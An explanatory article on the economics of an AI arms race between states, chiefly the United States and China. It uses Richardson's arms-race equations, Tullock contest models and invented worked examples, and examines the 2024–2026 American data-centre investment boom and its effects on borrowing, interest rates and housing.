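# Economic effects of an AI arms race between states

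## What an AI race between states is and how it reaches the economy

An AI arms race is a competition in which states speed up or expand their development of artificial intelligence because a rival state is doing so. The United States and China are the main competitors today. Most of the money goes into data centres (buildings full of computers that train and run AI models), the chips inside them and the power they need, and little of it buys weapons. This large-scale spending creates work and income, but it can also increase public debt and raise prices and interest rates for people who have nothing to do with AI. It is hard to tell how much of this comes from rivalry between states, since companies pay for most of the building and also compete with each other.

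This definition, like older ones, requires that rivalry cause the spending. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) uses the political scientist Michael Wallace's 1979 definition of an arms race as abnormally fast growth in the military spending of two or more nations at once, resulting from their rivalry and "not from domestic forces exogenous to this rivalry". Wallace considered growth of 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation normal for defence budgets. In an arms race, the rate exceeds 10 percent and can reach 20 or 25. By that standard, the article found no AI arms race, since one estimate put AI research at about $5 billion of the American defence budget for 2020, or 0.7 percent. That figure is now old and, more importantly, military budgets exclude nearly all the data centres. The wider definition still requires rivalry to cause the spending, but the spending need not be military.

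The historian Niall Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, describes two separate races, one among a handful of firms and one between two superpowers. The firms would presumably compete for the AI market even if China had no AI industry. Jason Furman, a Harvard economist, told Sweet (2026) in *Who'll win AI race?* that the companies' share prices and investment are what one would expect from firms trying to take most of a market, as Google did in search. Furman doubts that the investment will pay off, because customers can easily switch from one chatbot to another. But even a failed investment uses up chips and electricians' time. Cambridge's Bennett School, in *The AI Arms Race and economic security* (2026), called it tempting but misleading to view competition between nations in the same way as this corporate contest.

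The race between states and the race between companies influence each other. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that American technology companies invoke competition with China in newspaper advertisements, white papers and congressional hearings. A government that fears China has a reason to remove obstacles for those companies. Knowing who paid for a data centre is therefore not enough to tell which race the spending belongs to.

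### What each side calls winning

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* sets a goal of "global dominance" in AI. Its means include faster permits, a bigger electricity grid, more chipmaking at home, sales of American systems to allies and tighter export controls, which are legal limits on selling listed goods or technology abroad. In June 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, said he would count it as a win if American technology made up about 80 percent of the world's compute (the computing power used to train and run AI) in five years, according to MeriTalk's *Sacks Lays Out How US Can Win AI Race, Warns of Repercussions*.

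China's cabinet, the State Council (2025), wants AI agents and smart devices to pass 70 percent adoption by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. The five-year plan of March 2026 went further and made technological dominance a core goal of national security, according to Daily Sabah's *China unveils five-year plan to 'dominate' AI, tech race* (2026). Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) notes that the plan is also China's first major national policy document to mention artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most or all of the mental work people do.

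These goals have different economic consequences. A share of world compute is a relative goal, so whenever China builds more compute, the United States has to build more to stay at 80 percent. A country could pursue 90 percent adoption even without a rival, because it expects AI to make its economy more productive.

Other governments mostly want to avoid depending on either power. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates together plan to invest more than £100 billion in AI, according to Al Majalla's *Why the race to AI dominance has echoes of the Cold War* (2026), and the European Union, Japan, India and others are paying for their own AI capacity. It is debatable whether this counts as racing, since these states aren't trying to win, but some of their spending is a response to the two powers that are.

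The AI race has no clear finish line, according to both Furman and the law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026). In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, Arbel and Tokson point out that the space race had a flag on the Moon and AI has no equivalent. This is awkward for a treasury, because it has no end date for the extra spending.

### From rivalry to prices and interest rates

Rivalry between states affects the wider economy through four channels: more investment, government money, shortages and higher borrowing costs. To illustrate all four, suppose that companies in country A plan to spend $70 billion on data centres next year for ordinary commercial reasons. Officials in A then learn that country B is building faster, and they announce a $100 billion programme. It consists of the $70 billion the companies had already planned and $30 billion of new building.

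That $30 billion is the rise in investment. It enters the economy as spending on concrete, cables, cooling equipment and labour, and *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) finds that building and equipping American data centres already adds considerably to demand and GDP. The sum may grow because of what political scientists call a security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to feel safer make another feel less safe. Officials in B read A's announcement as a threat and enlarge their own plans, and officials in A take B's reply as proof that they were right to worry. Arbel and Tokson argue that talk of a race alone can start this cycle.

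Governments then have to decide how much to pay. They can give grants, tax breaks or cheap loans, or buy AI services for ministries and armies. The State Council's policy calls for fiscal support, long-term state capital and government purchasing. Washington has relied more on private money. Al Majalla puts federal AI contracts at just over $7 billion in 2026 and private investment at nearly $300 billion in 2025. Suppose the government of A pays $40 billion of the programme and the companies pay the other $60 billion. The companies had planned to spend $70 billion, so $10 billion of the public money replaces private money, and the $40 billion from taxpayers adds only $30 billion of building.

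The race then causes shortages, because a new chip factory or power station takes years to build and a country can't train thousands of electricians in a month. Ferguson's list of physical limits on the race includes chip factories, the lithography machines that print the chips, electricity and skilled building workers. When demand exceeds supply, sellers raise prices. If the programme makes chips and builders 10 percent more expensive, A's $100 billion buys only what about $91 billion would have bought before, and a hospital that needs an electrician also pays 10 percent more. These shortages may be temporary. John Williams, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, described the American economy in 2026 as caught in a race between available supply and surging demand, according to the Hong Kong business newspaper 信報 (*聯儲局丨威廉斯指目前利率處於合適位置*). He expected the imbalance to fade as new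 supply arrives, but called its size and duration highly uncertain.

The last channel is the price of borrowing. The government of A borrows its $40 billion by selling bonds, and the companies also borrow part of their share. Savers who already hold plenty of bonds want a higher return before they buy more. As prices rise, the central bank may also raise its own interest rate to slow spending, as the Federal Reserve did in September 2026, according to Morningstar's *Fed's Williams Says Still Work to Do* (2026).

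"The interest rate" can mean three different things. The nominal rate is the one written in the loan contract. The real rate is roughly the nominal rate minus expected inflation, so a loan at 5 percent when people expect prices to rise by 3 percent has a real rate of about 2 percent. The neutral rate is the real rate that neither speeds up nor slows down the economy. Economists have to estimate the neutral rate because nobody can observe it.

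An investment boom can raise the neutral rate. Suppose the central bank of A sets its nominal rate at 4 percent while people expect 3 percent inflation. The real rate is then 1 percent, and if the neutral rate is also 1 percent, the bank is neither stimulating nor slowing the economy. When the AI programme begins, more borrowers compete for the same savings at every interest rate, and the neutral rate rises to, say, 1.5 percent. The bank's 4 percent rate is now mildly stimulative, and the bank has to raise it to 4.5 percent to return to a neutral stance.

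A housebuilder who could make money with a loan at 5 percent may drop the project if the rate is 5.5 percent. Economists call this crowding out, when one kind of spending falls because another has taken up the funds, workers or materials. If A's extra $30 billion leads other people to cancel $12 billion of projects, total spending rises by only $18 billion. Crowding out is small when many workers and factories are idle, but it can be nearly complete when the economy is already running at full capacity.

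Crowding out harms the economy only if the displaced activity was worth more than what replaced it. *The Economics of War* (2026), a theoretical paper on military budgets, models heavy defence spending as displacing civilian investment, with some of the spending leading to new technology. Growth in the model is highest at a moderate military burden and falls beyond it. This result comes from simulations with plausible parameters, so the paper does not measure the optimum for any country. An AI programme might also do less damage than the same sum spent on missiles, since a data centre can serve paying customers.

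### Why two states might both keep spending

If A and B each spend an extra $30 billion and neither gains on the other, the spending has made neither more secure. Game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on what others choose, has a standard explanation for how this can happen between sensible governments. The central idea of that explanation is the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only its own choice.

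In this example, each state chooses either to race or to hold back. The payoffs below are invented, and a higher number means a better result for that state. Each pair lists A's payoff first.

| A's choice | B's choice | Prisoner's dilemma | Coordination game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold back | Hold back | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| Race | Hold back | 4, 1 | 2, 1 |
| Hold back | Race | 1, 4 | 1, 2 |
| Race | Race | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |

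In the prisoner's dilemma, state A does better by racing whatever state B does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if B holds back, and 2 instead of 1 if B races. The same is true for B, so the only Nash equilibrium is for both to race. Each then gets 2, although each would have had 3 if neither had raced. A promise to hold back means little because each state gains by breaking it, so an agreement needs some penalty for racing.

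The coordination game has two equilibria, one in which both states hold back and one in which both race. If B holds back, A would rather hold back too (3 against 2), and if B races, A would rather race (2 against 1). Restraint can last without any penalty for racing, provided each government can see what the other is doing and trusts what it sees. The danger is that a government will race if it merely suspects its rival of racing.

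The two games differ only in the payoff for racing alone, which is 4 in one and 2 in the other. Much of the debate about AI policy is about the size of that payoff, or how much a state gains by being first.

### The no-rival test

The cost of an arms race is the difference between what a country spends and what it would have spent without a rival state. In the invented example, the country would have spent $70 billion anyway, so rivalry accounts for $30 billion of the programme, even though a newspaper would report $100 billion and the government's budget would show $40 billion.

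The same goes for prices and interest rates, except that the effects may not be proportional to spending. If the whole programme raised the neutral rate by half a point, rivalry may well account for more than 30 percent of that rise. The extra orders arrive when the chip factories are already busy, so the last $30 billion could push prices and rates up more than the first $30 billion did.

Nobody can observe a figure like the $70 billion outside an invented example, and statements of motive are poor evidence for it. CEPA's *AI and Arms Races* describes declarations of an arms race as usually "tools of political rhetoric", often used to press for more spending, and an executive who invokes China before a Senate committee may mainly want lighter regulation. Government actions are better evidence, such as changing a budget soon after a rival's move or paying for something that has no commercial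 customer, like the high-security military data centres in the White House's plan. A state that buys more expensive domestic chips because it fears losing access to foreign ones is also responding to a rival.

The rivalry's net effect on spending can even be negative. It also led to export controls, which stop some Chinese companies from buying chips they would otherwise have bought. Without the rivalry, China might spend less on making its own chips and more on data centres that use American chips.

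## How much rivals spend: two standard models

Nobody can observe what a country would have spent without a rival, so economists rely on models, two of which are standard. In Lewis Fry Richardson's equations, governments react almost automatically to each other's budgets, while in Gordon Tullock's contest model they weigh the value of winning against its cost. Both models are decades old, and researchers have tested Richardson's against real budgets far more often.

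### Richardson's equations

Richardson was a Quaker physicist who served in an ambulance unit during the First World War and began there to write down the causes of war as equations. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, compares their place in the study of arms races to that of supply and demand in the study of markets. If country A spends x a year and country B spends y, A's equation is

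yearly change in x = ky − ax + g

The term ky represents A's reaction to its rival, with A's spending growing faster the more B spends. The term −ax represents what Richardson called fatigue, the way a large existing budget slows further increases. The constant g stands for grievance or ambition, which pushes A's spending up whatever B does. B has an equation of the same form.

Suppose both countries have the same k, a and g. Their budgets stop changing when both spend the same amount, s, and ks − as + g = 0, which gives s = g/(a − k).

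Now let g be 20 and a be 0.5, with spending in billions of dollars.

| Reaction to the rival (k) | Where each country's spending comes to rest |
|---|---|
| 0 | 40 |
| 0.3 | 100 |
| 0.4 | 200 |
| 0.5 or more | Nowhere: it grows without limit |

Raising k from 0.3 to 0.4 doubles both budgets. At 0.5 the reaction cancels the fatigue, and each country adds $20 billion every year. Above 0.5 the yearly increases get bigger. Smith notes that Richardson thought such growth could lead to war, though in principle it could also lead to bankruptcy.

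The first row is a rough answer to the no-rival test. A country that ignored its rival would spend $40 billion, so its reaction to the rival accounts for $60 billion of the $100 billion it spends at k = 0.3. Rivalry may account for more than that, because g may include some hostility towards the same rival.

The extra $60 billion builds up over several years. If both countries start at $40 billion, each adds $12 billion in the first year and $9.6 billion in the second, and the increases shrink as spending approaches $100 billion. In *Determining Military Expenditures*, Dunne, Perlo-Freeman and Smith (2009) express this feedback as a multiplier, 1/(1 − b), where b is how much a country eventually adds for each dollar its rival spends. Here b is k/a, or 0.6, so the multiplier is 2.5.

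One country's ambition also raises the other's budget. If g rises from 20 to 30 in A alone, A's spending settles at about $131 billion and B, in response, raises its own to about $119 billion.

Adding a third country can make spending unstable even when it would be stable between two. With k = 0.3, two countries settle at $100 billion each. If three countries each react that strongly to both of the others, the combined reaction is 0.6, which exceeds the unchanged fatigue of 0.5, so spending never settles. The equations also assume that governments respond immediately and in proportion. *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries* (2026) drops both assumptions by adding a time lag and a nonlinear term for propaganda.

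### What military budgets show

Richardson tested his equations on the two alliances that fought the First World War. Their military spending grew exponentially from 1908 to 1914, which he took as support. But the same growth could have come from arms makers and generals lobbying inside each country, or from both sides responding to a third. Smith calls this an identification problem, in which different explanations fit the same data. AI spending has the same problem, because American and Chinese companies may be responding to the same commercial opportunity.

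A more informative test is whether a country's budget responds to its rival's after allowing for other influences. Dunne and Smith (2007) reviewed such tests in *The Econometrics of Military Arms Races* and concluded that in theory k and the other constants are unlikely to stay the same over time, and that the evidence largely confirms this. India and Pakistan looked like the best case for Richardson's model, since their budgets fitted a stable pattern of action and reaction from 1962 to 1997. According to Smith, the pattern then seems to have broken down, at about the time both countries became nuclear powers. Even the earlier pattern is disputed, because Dunne and colleagues cite a 1994 analysis by Oren that finds no arms race once the model includes how hostile the two countries were. Results for the Cold War also depend on how researchers set up the equations.

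Dunne and colleagues estimated the average effect of rivals' military spending on a country's own in 136 countries between 1988 and 2003, allowing for income, population, war and democracy. When a country's rivals spent 10 percent more, its own military spending as a share of GDP rose by less than 0.1 percent, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. When all the countries that mattered to its security, friendly or not, spent 10 percent more, the share rose by about 1 percent, though this second estimate leaves out most members of NATO and the Warsaw Pact. But neighbours may be copying each other's purchases or facing the same regional threat, so this isn't good evidence of an arms race either.

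Responses also varied widely around the average. Of 35 countries with identifiable rivals, 8 spent significantly more when their rivals did, 5 spent significantly less, and 22 had no clear response. An earlier study by Dunne and Perlo-Freeman, using different data, found that rivals' spending had a strong effect.

One problem is that Richardson never specified what x measures. It could be a budget, a share of GDP or a number of warheads, and Smith points out that even the choice of exchange rate can change the result. Researchers can therefore blame a poor fit on the measure, or keep trying measures until one fits well. For AI, x might be capital expenditure (spending on long-lived assets such as data centres and chips) or compute.

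The military record therefore provides no value of k for the AI race. It is a good reason not to assume that a state always spends more when its rival does, although an average over 136 countries, most of them small, may be a poor guide to two superpowers.

### Tullock's contest

Richardson wrote, in a line that Smith quotes, that his equations describe "what people would do if they did not stop to think". In Tullock's contest, the players do stop to think. Two states compete for a prize worth V to whichever wins it, and each state's chance of winning equals its share of total spending. A state that does three quarters of the spending wins three times out of four, and the loser doesn't get its money back. If A spends x and B spends y, A can expect to gain

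V × x/(x + y) − x

A should keep spending until one more dollar adds one dollar to its expected winnings, which happens when Vy/(x + y)² = 1. B faces the same calculation, so x and y are equal in the Nash equilibrium. The condition then becomes V/(4x) = 1, so each state spends V/4.

Together, the two states spend half of what the prize is worth. For a prize of $400 billion, each spends $100 billion to get an even chance of winning, which it would also have had if both had spent $10 billion. When competition for a prize uses up its value, economists call it rent dissipation.

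An agreement to spend $10 billion each would be hard to keep. Under it, each state could expect to gain $190 billion. But if B kept to the agreement, A could raise its own spending to $53 billion, which would increase its chance of winning to 84 percent and its expected gain to more than $280 billion. The temptation is the same as in the prisoner's dilemma, except that each state chooses how much to spend instead of choosing between two options.

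A state may also fear what defeat would bring, such as dependence on the winner's technology. Suppose winning is worth W and losing costs L. An extra dollar makes the state more likely to gain W and less likely to lose L, so the stake is W + L and each state spends (W + L)/4. If W is $400 billion and L is $200 billion, each spends $150 billion. An even chance of gaining $400 billion or losing $200 billion is worth $100 billion on average, so after paying for the race each state expects to be $50 billion worse off. Dropping out would be worse, because the state would then lose $200 billion for certain.

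In this model, if officials on both sides overestimate the harm from defeat (L) by $100 billion, each state spends another $25 billion. A disaster that would strike both states whoever won adds nothing to the stake, because winning would not prevent it.

More rivals use up more of the prize, even though each of them spends less. Corchón, in *The theory of contests*, gives the general result for n equal rivals: each spends (n − 1)V/n². For a prize of $400 billion:

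| Rivals | Each spends ($ billion) | Total ($ billion) | Share of the prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 200 | 50% |
| 3 | 89 | 267 | 67% |
| 4 | 75 | 300 | 75% |
| 10 | 36 | 360 | 90% |

In Corchón's model, rivals spend less when their costs are unequal. Suppose export controls make every unit of compute four times as expensive for B, while the prize remains worth $400 billion to both states. A's chance of winning rises to 80 percent, and each state's spending falls from $100 billion to $64 billion. B spends less because each dollar adds less to its chance of winning, and A spends less because it needs fewer dollars to stay ahead. However, the controls may also increase B's grievance, and in Richardson's equations a higher grievance term, g, raises spending on both sides.

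The one-half figure also depends on costs rising in proportion to effort. If doubling the effort quadruples the cost, the formula in *How Wasteful is Signaling?* (2026) implies that two rivals use up only a quarter of the prize. Costs might rise this way for a country that has already used its best sites and cheapest power.

A real AI race also consists of many rounds. Deng, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests*, find that in long contests such as a tug-of-war, discouragement often keeps competitors' total spending below the value of the prize, even when the contest can go on forever. In a volatile environment, however, the incentive to compete can survive, and total spending may come close to the prize's full value. AI may be closer to the volatile case, at least among companies, because new models displace old ones within months.

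Economists still use Tullock's approach to study AI. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh use a contest of this kind to divide profits between two AI developers, and note that the players could also be states such as the United States and China.

### When the spending also produces something useful

Data centres, unlike missiles, can serve paying customers. Corchón allows for this by letting the prize grow with total spending. In the simplest version, each state gets back a fraction u of every dollar it spends, whether or not it wins. Each dollar spent then has a net cost of only 1 − u dollars, and two equal rivals spend V/(4(1 − u)) each.

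With a prize of $400 billion and u at 0.5, each state spends $200 billion, twice as much as when u is zero. Half of the $400 billion total comes back as useful output, so the net loss is $200 billion, the same as when u is zero. In this version of the model, the net loss is half the original prize for any u below 1. Total spending is therefore a poor measure of waste, because it rises with u while the net loss stays the same. If u reaches 1, the data centres pay for themselves and companies would build them even without a rival state.

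The same thing happens in Richardson's equations if AI revenue makes the burden easier to bear. With g at 20 and k at 0.3, lowering a from 0.5 to 0.4 doubles each country's spending from $100 billion to $200 billion. If a falls to 0.3, spending grows without limit.

Economists disagree about whether AI companies are already investing too much. *The AI investment race* (2026), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, models the investment boom as a race in which the winner takes most of the market. Firms in the model invest too much relative to what society gets back, because part of each firm's gain is revenue that others lose.

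Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, use weekly data from a large online marketplace for AI models and reach the opposite conclusion. They estimate that rival firms lose only about three quarters as much from a better model as buyers gain beyond what they pay. Firms ignore both effects, and because the buyers' gain is larger, they invest too little. But this calculation holds rivals' strategies fixed, so it leaves out the extra spending that one firm's new model provokes from the others. Since k measures that kind of reaction, the two papers may conflict less than they appear to.

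The useful product may not stay valuable for long. Zhang and colleagues find that a leading model loses half its share of the marketplace's revenue within 12 weeks and 96 percent within a year, and that newer models from rival firms take about four fifths of the lost share. They estimate that at least three quarters of a year's spending on new models replaces capability that competitors have made obsolete. This resembles the waste in Tullock's contest, but much of it is ordinary progress, because the old models work as well as before and buyers have left them for better ones. Capability that a developer carries over into its next models also loses value more slowly, by roughly 40 to 50 percent a year.

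These benefits complicate the case for an agreement to spend less. Suppose u is 0.5 and two states agree to cut their spending from $200 billion to $20 billion each. They save $360 billion and give up $180 billion of useful output, so together they are $180 billion better off. But if each dollar they cut would also have brought more than 50 cents of benefit to people outside the contest, such as customers who would have paid more for the service than they were charged, the agreement would make the world poorer.

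## The American data-centre boom, 2024 to 2026

The five biggest investors in AI data centres are Alphabet (Google's parent company), Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Their capital expenditure was about $200 billion in 2024 and may approach $1 trillion by 2027, according to Horwich's *How is AI influencing interest rates?* (2026), an article for the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis. Private investment in the United States totals about $5.5 trillion a year.

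*What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) adds up the same companies' spending from their filings and forecasts, and gets slightly higher totals.

| Year | Spending ($ billion) | Compared with US GDP | Compared with US private fixed investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 155 | 0.6% | 3% |
| 2024 | 226 | 0.8% | 4% |
| 2025 | 381 | 1.2% | 7% |
| 2026 (forecast) | 755 | 2.4% | 14% |
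| 2027 (estimate) | 1,090 | 3.4% | 19% |

These percentages are too high because they compare worldwide spending with American GDP alone. The research group Epoch AI uses 70 percent as a rough American share of such spending. At that share, the 2026 figure falls to about 1.7 percent of GDP, still slightly above the peak of the late-1990s telecommunications boom.

*The AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP* (Juniewicz, 2026) estimates that AI data centres came to about 0.8 percent of GDP in the first quarter of 2026, or roughly $250 billion a year. The estimate includes only investment inside the United States, and only computer spending above its earlier trend.

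Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft together spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84 percent more than a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). They expect to spend between $720 billion and $740 billion in 2026, up from the about $640 billion they planned in January.

### Cash and debt

These companies used to pay for their data centres out of income, but they are becoming less able to. The four companies' combined free cash flow, the cash a business brings in minus its capital expenditure, fell from $209 billion in the year to September 2025 to $62 billion in the year to September 2026. In the third quarter it was negative at Amazon, Alphabet and Meta. Epoch AI estimates that capital expenditure at the five largest investors has been growing by about 70 percent a year, while the cash from their operations has been growing by 23 percent.

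Bonds and loans have helped fill the gap. AI firms sold $243 billion of bonds in 2025, up from $79 billion in 2023, according to *AI and the global economy* (2026), a Bank for International Settlements bulletin by Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues. The 2025 total was about 8 percent of all bonds sold by non-financial companies. AI firms also owed $200 billion to private credit funds, which lend outside the banks and the bond market. By June 2026 the five largest investors had raised another $255 billion from bonds and new shares, more than twice as much as in all of 2025, according to Axios' *Wall Street is raining unprecedented cash on the hyperscalers* (2026).

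Some of the borrowing doesn't appear in the companies' own debts. Meta, for example, owns 20 percent of data-centre projects in Louisiana and Texas that are expected to cost $41 billion, and will rent the finished buildings. Other investors have to provide the remaining $33 billion or so. The asset manager PIMCO counted $822 billion of future lease commitments that the largest companies had yet to put on their balance sheets.

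The boom does not yet run mainly on debt. The four companies' combined free cash flow was still positive over the year, meaning that their operations brought in more cash than they spent on capital. But Amazon cannot draw on Microsoft's surplus, and its own free cash flow for the year was minus $42.4 billion, as Chittum reported in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (2026).

### Did data centres crowd out houses?

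Horwich reports that American private investment has stayed roughly flat as a share of GDP since 2018 despite the data-centre boom, because the shares of housing and, to a lesser extent, other construction fell. Other business spending has also been weak. Wachter and Wachter cite an estimate that corporate investment in equipment would have shrunk in late 2025 without AI.

There are two possible explanations for why total investment stayed flat. The boom may have mostly crowded out other investment, by taking money, electricians and steel that would otherwise have gone into houses. Or high interest rates may have depressed housing regardless, in which case total investment would have fallen without the data centres.

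Journalists have explained the fall in housing investment differently, and investment totals alone can't show who is right. In the government's first estimate for the third quarter of 2026, business investment grew at an annual rate of 12.7 percent, while housing investment fell at a rate of 3.3 percent, its sixth fall in seven quarters. Wiseman (2026), in *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter*, blamed high mortgage rates for the fall in housing. Rainey (2026), in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*, wrote that data centres had "squeezed out home building".

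The two causes also overlap, because AI companies' borrowing can raise interest rates. Suppose a family wants a 30-year mortgage of $400,000, and three things happen one after another. All the figures are invented.

| What changes | Mortgage rate | Loan | Monthly payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 5.0% | $400,000 | $2,147 |
| The central bank fights inflation caused by energy prices | 6.0% | $400,000 | $2,398 |
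| AI companies borrow heavily | 6.5% | $400,000 | $2,528 |
| Data centres make builders and materials more expensive | 6.5% | $408,000 | $2,579 |

The payment rises by $432 a month. The central bank's response to expensive energy accounts for $251 of that, and AI accounts for the other $181, or 42 percent. Most of AI's share comes through the interest rate, so an economist who attributed the whole rate increase to inflation would overlook most of AI's effect. If AI borrowing added only 0.1 percentage points to the mortgage rate, AI's share of the payment increase would be about 23 percent.

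Prices can help show whether housebuilding fell because of high interest rates or competition from data centres. If high rates were the only cause, builders would have less work, and steel prices and electricians' wages should fall. If data centres were outbidding housebuilders, steel prices and wages would rise even as housebuilding fell. Horwich reports that data-centre construction is pushing up the price of steel, which suggests that it is crowding out at least some housebuilding.

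Aldasoro and colleagues infer that AI investment has not come at the expense of housing or public works. Since late 2023, business investment has grown faster in countries that score well on an index of readiness for AI, and these countries also have higher total investment relative to GDP. But the index measures how well a country could use AI, which is a poor guide to how many data centres it is building. Countries that score well may also have invested more before the boom. This is weak evidence about the United States, where the boom is unusually large and housing investment did fall.

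High interest rates probably hurt American housing more than competition for builders did, though the evidence doesn't show exactly how much more. If rates fell and housing recovered while the AI boom continued, total investment would rise sharply, and the competition for workers and funds would be much easier to see.

### Why a huge investment can add nothing to growth

The government raised its estimate of American GDP growth in the third quarter of 2026 from an initial annual rate of 3.4 percent to 4.3 percent, partly because of the AI build-out (Brown, 2026, *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*). Investment adds to growth only while it is rising, however. GDP is the value of what a country produces in a year, so a company that spends $900 billion two years in a row adds $900 billion to GDP in each year but nothing to growth in the second.

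In the example below, GDP starts at $30 trillion, the rest of the economy grows by $600 billion every year, and all the AI equipment comes from domestic factories.

| Year | AI investment ($ billion) | Change ($ billion) | Added to growth (points) | GDP growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | – | – | – |
| 2 | 700 | +300 | 1.0 | 3.0% |
| 3 | 900 | +200 | 0.6 | 2.6% |
| 4 | 900 | 0 | 0 | 1.9% |
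| 5 | 800 | −100 | −0.3 | 1.5% |

The companies need more money in year 4 than in year 2, although the boost to growth has gone. Bill Dudley, a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, expects 2027 to resemble year 3, according to EconoTimes' *Dudley Sees AI Funding Needs Outlasting Their Growth Boost* (2026). He thinks AI investment will rise by less than it did in 2026 and so add less to growth, while the companies' need for finance keeps upward pressure on interest rates. Housing, durable goods and business investment outside AI could all suffer.

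Forecasts disagree on whether the yearly increase in spending will shrink. Wachter and Wachter's figures imply that it will, as Dudley expects, from $374 billion in 2026 to $335 billion in 2027. But the research firm TrendForce predicts that spending by nine American and Chinese companies will more than double to $957 billion in 2026 and exceed $1.5 trillion in 2027, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*. On that forecast, the increase would grow from about $490 billion in 2026 to at least $540 billion in 2027.

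Imported chips and servers make the domestic gain smaller in any year. When an American company buys a $1 million server from abroad, statisticians add $1 million to investment and subtract $1 million for imports, which leaves GDP unchanged because the server was made in another country. If $180 billion of the $300 billion increase in year 2 were spent on imported equipment, GDP would rise by $120 billion and the boost to growth would be 0.4 percentage points instead of 1.0.

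*Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* subtracted imports from the contribution of technology investment to US growth in 2025. This reduced the first-quarter contribution from more than 1 percentage point to almost 0.3. After the same adjustment, the contribution was 0.6 points in the second quarter and 0.2 in the third, and it made up about a fifth of all growth over the nine months. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, is American, but factories in Asia make most of the chips, and many of the servers come from Mexico. The official figures may understate the American share somewhat, since they can miss income that companies like Nvidia earn from chips they design but have manufactured abroad.

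Finished data centres also add to GDP by selling computing. The same paper estimates that a rack of 72 AI chips costs about $4.5 million, including its share of the building, and rents for between $6.6 million and $10.1 million a year. At those prices, a year's sales could be about as large as the original investment, which could soften the slowdown Dudley expects. The calculation assumes that the chips are always in use and that rents do not fall. The effect on GDP also depends on who buys the computing, because a household's chatbot subscription counts directly towards GDP, while a bank's AI bill is a cost of producing something else.

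### What Washington did

The federal government has helped the builders in several ways. In July 2025, on the day the White House published its AI Action Plan, President Trump signed an executive order, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure*, directing agencies to speed up environmental reviews for large projects, offer them federal land and prepare loans, grants and other support. Congress also passed a tax law that month that lets companies deduct the full cost of new equipment in the first year (bonus depreciation). In August the government took a stake of about 10 percent in the American chipmaker Intel.

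Some of this government support would probably have existed without competition from China. Bonus depreciation also covers tractors and machine tools, and Congress first introduced it in 2002. The Intel stake is more clearly part of the race, because officials worry about depending on Taiwanese factories that China could threaten, but that money supports chipmaking rather than data centres. The permits and land are harder to classify, since the companies wanted them for commercial reasons and the government said it was offering them to help win the race.

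*The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) helps to show how much such measures are worth by modelling the finances of a 100-megawatt American data centre over 12 years. The project is worth roughly $10 billion to its owner, and the model calculates how much of that value different setbacks would destroy.

| Setback | Loss of value ($ million) |
|---|---|
| Opening a year late | 543 |
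| Electricity costs twice as much | 441 |
| State tax incentives end | 338 |
| Opening three months late | 178 |
| Moderate tariffs on servers | 172 |
| Federal bonus depreciation ends | 61 |

The federal tax break is worth only 0.6 percent of the project, and moderate tariffs on servers would cost the owner almost three times as much. If faster permits also opened the data centre three months sooner, the tax break and faster permits together would be worth about $240 million, or 2.4 percent. These amounts are uncertain because much of the information is private, but a gain of this size can't explain why companies more than tripled their spending in two years.

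### Would the companies have built anyway?

Customer demand is a more obvious explanation for the boom. Chittum reports that in the third quarter of 2026, Google's cloud revenue more than doubled and revenue at Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, grew by 48 percent. Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, told analysts that "we still have demand that exceeds supply". Amazon expects its cloud business to grow by more than 40 percent in both 2027 and 2028. Government demand is tiny by comparison. The federal AI contracts for 2026 that Al Majalla reported equal about 1 percent of the four companies' planned spending.

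The companies also have reason to fear each other. Alphabet's shares fell by almost 13 percent in a day in October 2026, partly because investors worried that AI would hurt its search business. The timing also suggests commercial motives, since the five companies investing the most raised their spending by 51 percent in 2024, the year before the Action Plan.

Wachter and Wachter explain the whole boom without reference to rivalry between states. In their model, a company's best stock of AI equipment grows in proportion to how productive that equipment is, so they can work backwards from the investment to the productivity that would justify it. Planned spending through 2027 would be justified if the AI sector became about 2.7 times as productive. Profit could therefore explain the boom, but the model can't show whether it does, because it assumes that companies invest for profit. If policy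 or fear of China accounted for part of the spending, a smaller rise in productivity would justify the rest.

Executives' own explanations are weak evidence of their motives, because they have reason to emphasise profits to shareholders and China to senators. Fitzgerald counted no mentions of superintelligence (AI that greatly exceeds people at nearly all mental work) on Amazon's or Alphabet's latest earnings calls, but those calls are aimed at shareholders.

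The argument that rivalry with China has raised spending on data centres depends on shortages. A permit may be worth only a few percent of a data centre that would go ahead anyway, but it can determine whether another is built at all. In October 2026 Microsoft cut its planned spending for the year from $175 billion to $170 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity. When companies want to build more than they can, removing an obstacle leads directly to more spending. As a hypothetical example, if federal help with land, power and permits let the four companies build 10 percent more than they otherwise could, about $66 billion of the $730 billion they plan to spend in 2026 would be due to policy, even though the government had paid for almost none of it. Only the part due to policies that Washington adopted because of China would count as a cost of the race.

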